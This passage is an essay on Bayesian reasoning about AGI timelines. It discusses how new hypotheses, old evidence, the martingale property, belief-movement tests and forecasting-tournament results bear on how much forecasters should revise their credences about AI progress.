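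Bill Benzon, who commented on Aaronson's 2022 post, reacted to GPT-3 in roughly this way. While Aaronson concluded that everyone should worry about AI, Benzon concluded that the space of possible minds was even larger than he had thought. In *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (New Savanna, 2022), he compares building AGI to repairing a string of 10,000 Christmas lights that stays dark until every bulb works. In this analogy, GPT-3's developers replaced some dead bulbs, but nobody knows whether a few hundred or several thousand remain. He traces his caution to the era of symbolic AI, when he believed that a program able to read Shakespeare in an interesting way was within 20 years' reach, and then watched the field collapse in the 1980s.

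The carving rule fits badly with his reaction. Each new theory shrinks the catch-all, and if ten theories in turn took a quarter of what was left, it would fall from 20% to about 1%. Yet someone who discovers a gap in her list has some evidence that there are others. She can allow for this by deciding that the catch-all should have been larger all along, but that means changing another prior after seeing the result.

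Aaronson drew a different lesson from his own mistake. In 2009 he thought he was as uncertain as anyone could be, but he demanded evidence only from people who expected dramatic change. He now warns against treating ignorance as a reason to assume that everything will stay basically the same. By the same reasoning, a high probability that the right explanation is one no one has thought of is no reason to expect AGI to be far off.

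### When a new idea should change the old odds

Economists had already proposed keeping the old odds, a rule they called "reverse Bayesianism". Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that it isn't a general rule of rationality. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You have observed nothing new, but an affair should now seem less likely relative to friendship, because you are now aware of an innocent reason for friends to meet in secret.

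A new idea can shift the odds even when it only divides up the old possibilities. Suppose you are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and it occurs to you for the first time that its language could be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is simple-minded and will have picked something easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so you now think a thriller is more likely than before.

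A defender of the rule could split each case into two steps. First the person thinks of the new idea, which doesn't change the odds, and then they learn something that does. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing in the second step could count as learning, so the only reason to add it is to save the rule. They accept that the rule may be right for mutually exclusive theories, which is the case Wenmackers and Romeijn had in mind.

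That exception covers A, B and N if they are rival accounts of how AGI will come about. It doesn't cover dates, because each account is compatible with many. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at 20% under A, 40% under B and 30% under the catch-all, which comes to 28% overall. Under N, progress is much faster and the chance is 80%. If she moves 5% of her total probability from the catch-all to N and leaves the chance under the rest of the catch-all at 30%, her overall figure rises to 30.5% before she counts the surprising result, and to 46% after. The odds between A and B stay the same throughout, but the odds between an early and a late date change a good deal, and it would be a mistake to hold them fixed.

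### An endless supply of explanations

If a Bayesian has a fixed list of hypotheses that includes the truth, and the evidence keeps coming, her predictions will almost certainly converge on the right ones. Sterkenburg and de Heide asked whether this guarantee still holds when other people can add theories as she goes along. They proved that she loses it under every version of Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule, even if the truth is already on her list, because people may keep adding false theories that fit the past evidence too closely.

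Suppose, for example, that a coin is fair and the forecaster has listed that hypothesis. After ten tosses, someone proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence and that the next toss will be heads. This theory gives the ten tosses a probability of 1, compared with 1/1,024 for a fair coin. If she gives it a prior probability of 1%, its probability rises to 91%, and she becomes nearly certain of heads. When tails comes up, she has to drop the theory, but by then someone may have a new one that fits all eleven tosses. She could go on like this forever without settling on the true hypothesis, that the coin is fair.

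Their remedy limits the priors of new theories and removes the advantage of fitting past evidence. The forecaster treats the old evidence as if it were just as probable under the new theory as she thought it was at the time. In the earlier example, she had given the surprising result a 5% chance, so N stays at 5% and A at 50%. N can reach 34.5% only after a second result of the same kind.

The guarantee matters little for AI, since it concerns unlimited evidence and the field has had perhaps a few dozen real surprises. The danger of overfitting matters more, because every major model release prompts new explanations of why it was bound to happen. But the remedy is harsh, because a forecaster who first heard of the scaling hypothesis the day after she read about GPT-3 could not count GPT-3 as evidence for it.

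### Can evidence support a theory that came later?

Scientists do count old evidence in favour of new theories. In 1915 physicists took Mercury's orbit as strong support for general relativity, although astronomers had known about the orbit's oddity for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayes' rule seems to forbid it. If a physicist is already certain of the evidence E, then P(E) = 1, and so is P(E | H) for any hypothesis H that she considers possible:

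P(H | E) = P(H) × 1 / 1 = P(H)

So the evidence can't raise her credence in H, however well H explains it.

The worked example avoided this problem by going back to the credences the forecaster would have had before the result. That is the natural solution, but she has to imagine not knowing something she knows. In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber suggested another, which is to update on the discovery that a theory entails the evidence. The physicists of 1915 already knew about the orbit, but they could update on learning that the new theory entailed it. This describes many changes of mind in AI quite well. Someone may have read GPT-3's results without much interest and changed her mind months later, when she saw that a simple hypothesis would have led her to expect them.

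Glymour also considered the reply that an ideal Bayesian would have thought of every theory in advance and so would never meet a new one. According to Aronowitz, he answered that this gives up on explaining how scientists argue. He thought a theory was more than a list of its consequences, since a complete list of everything relativity predicts would not explain anything. His objection is serious for Bayesian accounts of science in general, but going back to the earlier credences is usually good enough for deciding how far to revise a credence. The main risk, as in the table of shares, is that the forecaster will overrate the theory that has just impressed her.

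### Does predicting a success earn more support than explaining it?

In the nineteenth century, William Whewell thought a theory deserved special trust when it correctly predicted facts that nobody had used in constructing it. John Stuart Mill disagreed. He thought such predictions impressed only people who knew little about science, because a theory fits the facts equally well whether it was proposed before or after they were known.

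Bayes' rule seems to support Mill, since the probability of a result under a theory doesn't depend on when anyone thought of the theory. But someone who explains a result afterwards can adjust the theory to fit. Suppose N comes in ten versions that were equally plausible beforehand. One gave the result a 50% chance and the other nine gave it 5%. As with paradigms and their variants, the chance of the result under N is the average, 9.5%, so the result raises the probability of N from 5% to only 9%. A commentator who picks out the successful version afterwards and gives it all of N's initial 5% will put its probability at 34.5%.

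Someone who predicts a result has to choose a version of their explanation before knowing which one will fit, so outsiders can tell that it wasn't adjusted to match the result. When they can check this in some other way, the timing matters much less. General relativity had no adjustable part that Einstein could have tuned to Mercury's orbit, so it mattered little that astronomers had measured the orbit first. Broad views about AI are much easier to adjust. "Scale is what matters" could mean more parameters, more data, more training by reward or longer reasoning, and a supporter can emphasise whichever one has just worked.

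Explanations can also quickly come to seem inevitable. Gwern observed that, two years after GPT-3, people were dismissing its results as mere engineering that nobody could have doubted. Because of hindsight bias, some of them may sincerely have misremembered what they had expected, so a claim to have predicted a success is weak evidence without a record from the time.

### The theory and the person who predicted it

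As with the Olympiad forecasts of 2021, a successful prediction can reveal more about the predictor than about the theory. Kurzweil was one of the few who predicted roughly what happened. Aaronson was unimpressed, because Kurzweil had made many other confident predictions, such as a "Singularity" around 2045, which seemed too precise to come from any sound method. A comment under Aaronson's later post, signed by Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, describes the same conflict. Some of Kurzweil's predictions seemed to Norvig to rest on little more than the assumption that exponential curves continue, but many had come true, and Kurzweil's record was better than Norvig's. Norvig said he therefore trusted Kurzweil's predictions more than his own and had moved closer to Kurzweil's views over the years.

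Suppose that 1,000 people make bold forecasts about AI. Five of them have real insight and a 50% chance of being right, while the other 995 have a 1% chance. On average, 2.5 insightful people and about ten lucky ones will be right. Someone whose forecast came true therefore has a 20% chance of having insight, up from 0.5%, though luck is still the more likely explanation. A second, independent success would raise that chance to 93%. So Norvig was right to look at the whole record, as long as he also counted the forecasts that failed.

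The success of language models would support the thesis that computing power is what matters just as strongly if Kurzweil had never written about it. His record matters, though, to people who can't judge the thesis for themselves. If he has often been right, they have a reason to give his next idea a larger share of the catch-all's probability than they would give a stranger's.

Aaronson gives Yudkowsky "world-historic credit" for having spent 20 years telling everyone to worry about AI. But he also says Yudkowsky seems to have expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to AI, which isn't how the progress came about. One reader told Aaronson that he had been wrong for the right reasons and Yudkowsky right for the wrong ones. If that is correct, people have reason to trust Yudkowsky more than they did in 2009 about what deserves attention, but less about how AGI will be built.

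## Should you be able to predict your own change of mind?

Some people moved towards the scaling hypothesis after GPT-3, again after the Olympiad golds, and again after the proofs of 2026. A person with that history may well expect the next surprise to move her in the same direction. If so, it seems she should change her mind now.

Bayesian reasoning partly agrees. The martingale property is the rule that a Bayesian's present credence equals the average of the credences she expects to hold later. (In mathematics, a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value is always its current value.) To derive it, start from the fact that a hypothesis H can be true either together with some evidence E or without it:

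P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

P(H | E) is the credence she will have if she sees E, and P(H | not E) is the credence she will have if she doesn't, so the right-hand side is her average later credence, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is. This is why the large rise and the small fall cancelled out for the forecaster who was waiting for a model to run a month of experiments. Repeating the step extends the rule to any number of later updates.

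### The direction can be predictable

People often remember this rule as the stronger claim that a Bayesian can't predict which way her view will move. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026), a post that charts how AI forecasters have revised their dates, says that "Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update". *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), which uses the rule to test how language models revise their beliefs, correctly states it as an average but also says informally that the direction should be unpredictable.

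The forecaster waiting for the experiments is a counterexample, since she gives them only a 9.5% chance of success and so is 90.5% sure that her credence will fall. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a starker one in an essay written soon after the release of GPT-4. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it, should be 99% sure that her credence will rise. She still shouldn't raise her credence in advance, because a 99% chance of rising one point is exactly balanced by a 1% chance of falling 99 points.

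Good forecasts can drift steadily in one direction. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) uses the example of the 2022 French presidential election. In January of that year, the forecasting site Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning. A forecaster who agreed should have thought the next piece of news would probably favour Macron. Good news might have raised her credence to 63% and bad news lowered it to 54%, which averages to 60% if good news was twice as likely as bad. If Macron then won, her record would probably show many small rises and a few larger falls.

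Lewis was partly answering Yudkowsky, who had written that a better Bayesian spends her life watching others move in "excruciatingly predictable directions" while her own beliefs take a "random epistemic walk". But one person can predict how another's beliefs will shift without either of them making a mistake, because the rule covers only what a person expects given what she knows. If deep learning suffices for AGI, the forecaster's credence after the experiments will be 34% on average, and if it doesn't, 28%. An onlooker who is sure that deep learning suffices should therefore expect her credence to rise on average, even though she should expect no average change.

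Correctly predicting that other people will move towards your view doesn't show that you are the better forecaster. Lewis imagines ten questions on which a well-calibrated crowd says 90% and one forecaster says 99%. If nine of the events happen, the crowd will have moved towards the forecaster nine times, and she will look far-sighted. But she still does worse than the crowd under any scoring method that rewards honest probabilities, because she was almost certain about the tenth event and wrong. An early enthusiast for scaling who has watched sceptics change their minds may have been overconfident in the same way.

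### Carlsmith's GPT-6 and the river

Carlsmith's essay is about the probability of "doom", an existential catastrophe caused by AI whose aims conflict with ours. GPT-6 did not exist when he wrote it. He imagines someone who is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and who puts the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her overall credence in doom should be:

80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%

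She should expect to become more worried, since there is an 80% chance that her estimate will rise to 50%. But that would be a rise of only 8 points, and the alternative is a fall of 32 points.

Carlsmith thinks many people would instead say about 10% now, because a distant system doesn't feel frightening, and then jump to 50% when they met it. Those figures are inconsistent, because an 80% chance of being at 50% later requires a credence of at least 40% now, even if a disappointing GPT-6 would take it to zero. Someone who foresaw the jump could make money by offering to buy, for $30 and only if GPT-6 turned out scary smart, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. A person who expected to value the ticket at $20 in that case would agree to sell, but would value it at $50 when the time came.

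Carlsmith had made a similar mistake. In a 2021 report he put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives about 8%, which implied that if such AI existed, he would still be about 92% confident of avoiding doom. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate.

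In the newspaper and election examples, the person expects to move towards what she already thinks is true. Carlsmith considers this the usual pattern, but he describes an exception suggested by the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign a mile ahead will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your credence that you will die is therefore 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign, in which case your credence will rise to 10%. If you do see the sign, your credence will drop to zero. So you should expect to become more confident of something you think probably won't happen.

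Views about paradigms can have the same structure. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is an 80% chance that companies will keep building larger models through the 2030s, and a 10% chance that scaling will produce AGI if they do. Her credence that scaling will produce AGI is then 8%. She should expect it to rise gradually as the spending continues, even though she thinks scaling will fail, but the spending alone should raise it only to 10%. If it reaches 50%, either something else surprised her or the 8% was wrong.

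### How far can a credence of 1% rise?

The martingale property also limits the chance that a small credence will become a large one. Let p be a person's credence now, and q the chance that it will ever reach x times p. Her average later credence is at least q × x × p, because a credence can't be negative in the remaining cases. Since that average has to equal p:

q × x × p ≤ p, so **q ≤ 1/x**

The argument needs one more step to cover the word "ever". We freeze her credence when it first reaches x times p, and if it never does, we use her final credence. Freezing it doesn't change the average, just as a gambler in a fair game with limited stakes can't gain on average by choosing when to leave.

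The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2023) uses this device on a puzzle about a cable technician who will come between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., with every moment equally likely. At some moment just after 8, nobody will have come yet and your credence in an afternoon visit will be slightly above 50%, so you seem able to predict a rise with certainty. But for any time you name in advance, such as 8:05, the technician may already have come, and your average credence is still 50%. Pruss proves that someone who updates in separate steps can't be certain that her credence will ever exceed its present value.

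The same example shows that the 1/x bound can't be improved in general. If nobody has come by 10:40, your credence in an afternoon visit will reach 75%, one and a half times its starting value. The chance of that is exactly two in three, which equals the bound.

For a researcher who gives a paradigm 1%, the bound implies:

| Later credence in the paradigm | Greatest chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|
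| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

If a researcher thinks there is a one in four chance that some model in the next few years will raise her credence to 10%, her credence should already be at least 2.5%. Carlsmith applies the same bound to people who say they will keep their probability of doom below one in a thousand until the argument has passed peer review. If they think there is a 10% chance that the argument will be published in *Nature*, and publication there would raise their probability above 1%, it should already be above one in a thousand.

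The same limit applies to enthusiasts. Someone who is 99% sure that scaling suffices thinks there is a 1% chance that it doesn't, so she should expect at most a 10% chance that her confidence will ever fall to 90%.

### Movement and uncertainty

People can also change their minds too much without ending up far from where they started. Suppose a researcher's credence in the scaling hypothesis goes from 20% to 50%, 30%, 60% and then 40% as four results come out. Each step might be reasonable, but it is odd for results that justify such large shifts to leave the researcher still so uncertain.

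Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this intuition into a test. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and zero at certainty. They then compare two quantities:

- **Movement** is the sum of the squared changes in credence.
- **Uncertainty reduction** is p(1 − p) at the start minus p(1 − p) at the end.

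For a Bayesian, the two are equal on average. Suppose her credence moves from p to r in one step. Subtracting the uncertainty reduction from the movement and simplifying gives:

(r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r)

The martingale property means that r equals p on average, so the right-hand side is zero on average. Adding up the steps extends the result to a path of any length.

The researcher's path gives:

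Movement = 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.26

Uncertainty reduction = (0.2 × 0.8) − (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.16 − 0.24 = −0.08

Her beliefs moved a great deal, and she became less certain. That is a warning, but movement equals the reduction in uncertainty only on average, and individual paths vary widely even when the reasoning is perfect. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone watching two coin tosses and estimating the chance that both will be heads. She starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, she drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty, although neither outcome of the first toss leads to exactly that much movement.

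The 1/x bound gives an idea of how unusual the researcher's history is. A Bayesian at 20% has at most a 40% chance of reaching 50%. From there she has at most a 71% chance of falling to 30%, then 50% of reaching 60%, then 67% of falling to 40%. The product is 9.5%, so up to about one Bayesian in ten could have swung this much, and someone who searched the records of many researchers could find several such paths without finding anyone irrational. The smallest movement that Augenblick and Rabin can prove is enough to reject a single path at the usual 5% level, starting from 50%, is about 2.07, which would take more than 30 swings of the size of hers.

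The practical test therefore pools many belief paths. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. They applied it to three data sources by dividing movement by uncertainty reduction, a ratio that would be about 1 for a Bayesian.

| Source of the probabilities | Movement ÷ uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting 291 world events, 2011–2014 | 1.20 |
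| The FanGraphs algorithm for predicting baseball games, 2006–2010 | 0.93 |
| Prices on the betting market Betfair during sports matches, 2006–2014 | 1.05 |

The volunteers' estimates moved 20% more than their growing certainty justified. This was partly a personal trait, because volunteers whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second. FanGraphs' estimates moved slightly too little. The betting market came closest to the Bayesian standard, and its ratio of movement to gained certainty fell to 1.01 once Augenblick and Rabin left out very small trades.

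Measurement error can also produce a high score. If the numbers people report vary randomly around what they believe, this noise adds movement without adding certainty. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that explaining the volunteers' score would take noise of about 13 points either way at a credence of 50%, which they consider implausibly large. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) corrected for such noise when they tested language models that choose laboratory experiments, and the models' credences still moved too much.

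A good score is weak evidence of good reasoning. A researcher who ignores every result has no movement and no uncertainty reduction, so she passes for as long as the question stays open. Opposite errors can also cancel out, as when someone overreacts to weak evidence and underreacts to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports this pattern.

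### Why a median AGI date slips

AI forecasters often summarise their views as a median date, the date by which they give AGI a 50% chance of arriving. It is the statistic with the longest record in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), for example. A median date can drift even if the forecaster's view of AI never changes.

Suppose a researcher thinks AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, provided it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it hasn't arrived after n years is 0.95^n, which falls to 50% after about 13.5 years. After each year without AGI, she still gives every coming year a 5% chance, so her median arrival date is again about 13.5 years away, one year later than her previous estimate.

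| Forecast made at the start of | Median date | Chance of AGI by the end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | mid-2040 | 64% |
| 2032 | mid-2045 | 54% |
| 2037 | mid-2050 | 40% |
| 2042 | mid-2055 | 23% |

There has been nothing to learn about the yearly chance, but a critic who saw only the medians might conclude that she keeps being wrong and refusing to learn.

A constant chance is a simplification. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes a model in which every year without AGI counts as a failed attempt and lowers the estimated chance of success in the next year. In the simplest version, Laplace's rule, the median wait after n failed years is n + 1 years. Counting from 1956, as one version of the model does, gives 65 failures by 2021 and a median wait of 66 years. A year later the wait is 67 years, so the median date is two years later. Open Philanthropy's report, on which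 the model is based, found severe problems with using Laplace's rule for AGI and replaced it with a broader family of rules. But any forecaster who treats AGI's absence as evidence that it is hard should expect her median date to move back by more than a year for each year without AGI.

The martingale property applies to averages, not medians, so the average date does obey it. With a constant 5% chance of AGI each year, the average wait is 20 years, and each year there is a 95% chance that the average date slips by one year and a 5% chance that AGI arrives 19 years ahead of it. These cancel out. But average dates are a poor choice because remote possibilities dominate them. Raising the chance of a thousand-year wait from 1% to 3% adds about 20 years to the average, and if there is any chance that AGI never comes, the average is infinite. Augenblick and Rabin also prove that, unless one knows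 something about the range of possible outcomes, no series of averages is improbable for a Bayesian, however erratic it is.

It is better to track the probability that AGI, under a fixed definition, will arrive by a fixed date. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) shows that the probability of a quantity falling below a fixed threshold obeys the martingale property, and that its squared changes should add up to p(1 − p) on average by the time the outcome is known. The last column of the table gives a probability of this kind. It also drifts downwards, but by an amount the forecaster can calculate. If she starts at 64%, she should expect to be at 62% a year later if AGI hasn't arrived and she has learned nothing else. If she is at 70% instead, something other than the passage of time raised her credence by eight points, and she can look for the cause.

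Even this record can't show on its own whether she reasons well. If 2046 ends without AGI, her yearly figures will have fallen from 64% to zero with a movement of only 0.02, against an uncertainty reduction of 0.23. She will look extremely slow to update, although she did nothing wrong, because the large jumps happen only if AGI arrives. AGI's first arrival can happen only once, so a test of her habits has to use many smaller questions, preferably ones that a single breakthrough wouldn't settle together.

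### When is predictable drift a fault?

A person makes a mistake if she expects her credence to rise on average, trusts the judgement that will raise it, and doesn't raise it now. Carlsmith caught himself doing this. He had agreed with a friend who said that intelligent agents on Earth would soon be living in simulations. Some months later he read about 25 AI agents that researchers had put into a small simulated town, and he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself. Beforehand he would have given a very high probability to seeing something like that, so it should hardly have changed his view. Someone who had long expected AI to win Olympiad gold, and whose views on AGI changed sharply when it did, should ask whether she made the same mistake.

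A change of mind that comes from rethinking old arguments is different, because the martingale property describes a reasoner who has already worked out everything that follows from her beliefs, and nobody has done that. Carlsmith could have raised his 5% without any new evidence, by dividing it by 65% and asking whether he believed the answer. If a person can tell what further thought would lead her to believe, she should believe it now. Usually she can't tell, and then a change that follows reflection corrects an error.

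Limited computation can also make people's stated probabilities unreliable. Carlsmith imagines someone who, pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10^50 and a moment later one in 10^40. By the 1/x bound, she should have been almost certain that she would never make that revision. Accusing her of misreading the evidence would be silly, since neither figure came from a considered view. A milder version of this problem affects serious questions. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can hold only some of the evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which considerations are prominent that day. If this explains why the researcher's credence in scaling went from 20% to 50%, then 30%, 60% and 40%, she might do best to report the average, 40%, until she learns something new.

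Nor should people defer to a future self they distrust. Carlsmith's example is a man with a fear of flying, who knows that once he is on board he will think a crash much more likely. He shouldn't raise his estimate today. More precisely, a person trusts her later judgement if, for every credence q that she might come to hold:

P(H | her later credence in H is q) = q

If this is true for every q, averaging over the possible values gives the martingale property. The nervous passenger doesn't meet this condition, because learning that he will feel 30% sure of a crash would not make him think a crash 30% likely. A researcher might similarly expect a product launch to dazzle her, or expect to absorb the views of a new employer. Carlsmith is generally inclined to trust his future self, who will have seen more. He adds that someone who would defer to her future self if she became more alarmed must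 also defer if she became calmer.

Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, argues that predictable drift is sometimes rational even in a person who trusts her judgement. His example is a puzzle about whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make a word. If you find a word, you know the answer. If you don't, the evidence is ambiguous, because you may have missed one. Suppose you start at 50% and would spot half of the words that exist. You then have a 25% chance of finding a word, which would raise your credence to 100%. If you find nothing, your credence should fall to 33% by Bayes' rule. But if you are unsure how good you are at such puzzles and drop only to 45%, your average later credence is 59%, and over many puzzles you will predictably drift upwards. Dorst proves that, when evidence is ambiguous in this way, such drift can happen even though you should expect each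 step to make you more accurate.

Tests of AI methods are often lopsided in the same way. A proof checker can confirm a success, but a failure may be due to the method's limits or only to a poor prompt or too little computation. A forecaster who discounts failures for that reason will drift towards thinking the method powerful. Dorst's argument partly excuses her, but less so if she can estimate how often such failures are misleading, or decide before each test what a failure would show.

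The rule also assumes a fixed list of hypotheses. A forecaster can predict that she will assign less probability to "something not on my list" as she thinks of new theories. This doesn't violate the rule, because the phrase no longer refers to the same possibilities once the list has changed.

None of these constraints is a reason to change one's mind slowly. Suppose a researcher who gave the scaling hypothesis 1% looks at all the evidence again and thinks 50% is right. If her 1% was reasonable, the 1/x bound gave her at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 50%. She now has good reason to doubt that it was, so she shouldn't settle on 10% just to be consistent with it. She should check whether she used to know something that she has since forgotten. If not, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and moving to 50%.

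## Do people revise too little or too much?

Psychologists began comparing people's judgments with Bayes' rule in the 1960s, using bags of poker chips so they could calculate the right answer. In an example from Ward Edwards, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at 70% or 80%. The right answer is 97%, because the four extra red chips raise the odds from even to (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1. Psychologists call this habit of revising too little "conservatism".

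In 1973 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described base-rate neglect, which can make people revise their views too much. They told one group of students that some personality sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another group that it held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same sketches and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. Their answers were nearly the same, although by Bayes' rule their odds should have differed by a factor of (7/3)^2, or 5.4. The students mostly ignored the makeup of the pool and went by how much each man sounded like an engineer.

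A single equation covers both mistakes:

**log(posterior odds) = a × log(prior odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio)**

For a Bayesian, the exponent on the prior odds (a) and the exponent on the likelihood ratio (b) are both 1. Conservatism means that b is below 1, and base-rate neglect means that a is below 1. One person can make both mistakes. If a researcher starts at 10% and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, she should move to 50%. But if her a is 0.5 and her b is 0.7, she ends at 61%. She moves too far even though she underweights the evidence, because she also underweights her low prior.

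### Weak signals and strong ones

Most laboratory studies found conservatism, but they had tested only fairly strong evidence. Augenblick and colleagues checked a list of more than 500 experimental conditions from 21 papers and found none in which a signal pointed the right way less than 60% of the time. Their experiment in March 2021 included much weaker signals. They told 500 online volunteers that a computer had picked either a green or a purple deck of cards, with equal probability. In one version, the green deck might be 52% diamonds and 48% spades, and the purple deck the reverse. Each volunteer saw one card and stated the chance of each deck, and more accurate answers gave a better chance of a $100 bonus. The proportions varied to give 16 different strengths of evidence.

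They overreacted to weak cards and underreacted to strong ones. With the very weakest cards, they acted as if the evidence were twice as strong as it was. The switch came at cards that pointed the right way 64% of the time. Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers, in which the log of the likelihood ratio that people act on is 0.88 times the true log raised to the power 0.76. It gives these typical answers:

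| Likelihood ratio of the card | Correct credence | Typical credence on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 52% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 61% |
| 1.8 | 64% | 64% |
| 9 | 90% | 83% |
| 19 | 95% | 88% |

On the same curve, the forecaster who was waiting for a model to run a month of experiments would assign that success a ratio of 3.1 instead of 4, and the poetry prize a ratio of 1.3 instead of 1.25.

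When the volunteers could buy cards, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. When they saw three cards at once, they gave too little weight to the number of cards. People who scored higher on a short test of careful reasoning, and people who had already had some practice, made smaller errors in both directions.

Experiments with small bonuses and abstract decks may be a poor guide to how professionals behave with money at stake, so Augenblick and colleagues also analysed more than five million trades on sports matches and four million daily prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. They compared how far the probabilities implied by prices moved with how much uncertainty fell, two quantities that are equal on average for a Bayesian. Months before an option expired, the day's news was only slightly informative about where the index would end up, but prices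 swung back and forth as if it were more informative. In the last two weeks the news was much more informative, and prices moved no more than they should have, and sometimes less.

If researchers treat AI news the same way, they will react too much to each demonstration and product launch, and too little both to the rare result that strongly favors one hypothesis over another and to many results that point in the same direction. This is only an analogy, because the volunteers knew the proportions in each deck, while nobody knows the likelihood ratio of a benchmark score.

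### How experts defend a failed forecast

Unlike the volunteers, who had no reason to care which deck the computer had picked, experts often care a great deal whether their own view is right. Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* analyses forecasts that Tetlock, a psychologist, collected from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. He asked some of them beforehand how likely an outcome was if their own view of the world was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Those two answers give a likelihood ratio, so he could work out how far each expert ought to revise their view once the outcome was known. Experts who had been wrong usually revised their views less than their own answers implied they should. The shortfall was larger among "hedgehogs", Tetlock's name for people who explained most things by one big idea, than among "foxes", who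 drew on many ideas.

Experts who had been wrong gave similar excuses whatever their politics. Some said the conditions for their prediction had never been met, an outside shock had interfered, or the predicted event had almost happened. Others said they were wrong only about the timing, politics is too unpredictable to test anyone's theory, or they had made the right mistake because the opposite one would have been worse.

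Any of these defenses can be true. Herbert Simon expected a computer to be chess champion by 1967, and one was thirty years later, so he could fairly have said that only his timing was off. When Gary Marcus replied to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an exceptional mathematician had guided the model, he was arguing that the conditions for a test of AGI had not been met, and he had a point. Tetlock complained that experts used such arguments mainly after their forecasts failed. Hardly anyone whose forecast came true said that it had nearly failed, or that it came true only because of an outside shock.

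### What forecasters expected in 2022

Tetlock later ran forecasting tournaments and called the best performers superforecasters. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which had been settled by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that later happened. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY is a test of understanding long passages.

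| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Their forecast for the Olympiad was well below Paul Christiano's 8%, which was itself less accurate than Eliezer Yudkowsky's 16%.

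The specialists were less wrong, and the four results favour them by somewhere between 3.7 to 1 and 65 to 1, probably nearer the lower figure. The higher figure comes from multiplying the ratios for the four results, which would be correct if the results were independent. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. The lower figure assumes that any future with an Olympiad gold would also have contained the three benchmark scores, so the chance of all four results is simply the chance of the gold.

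The same forecasters who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about climate technology, so their errors on AI don't show that cautious forecasters are always too slow to believe in technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

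Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules suited many of the questions, which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

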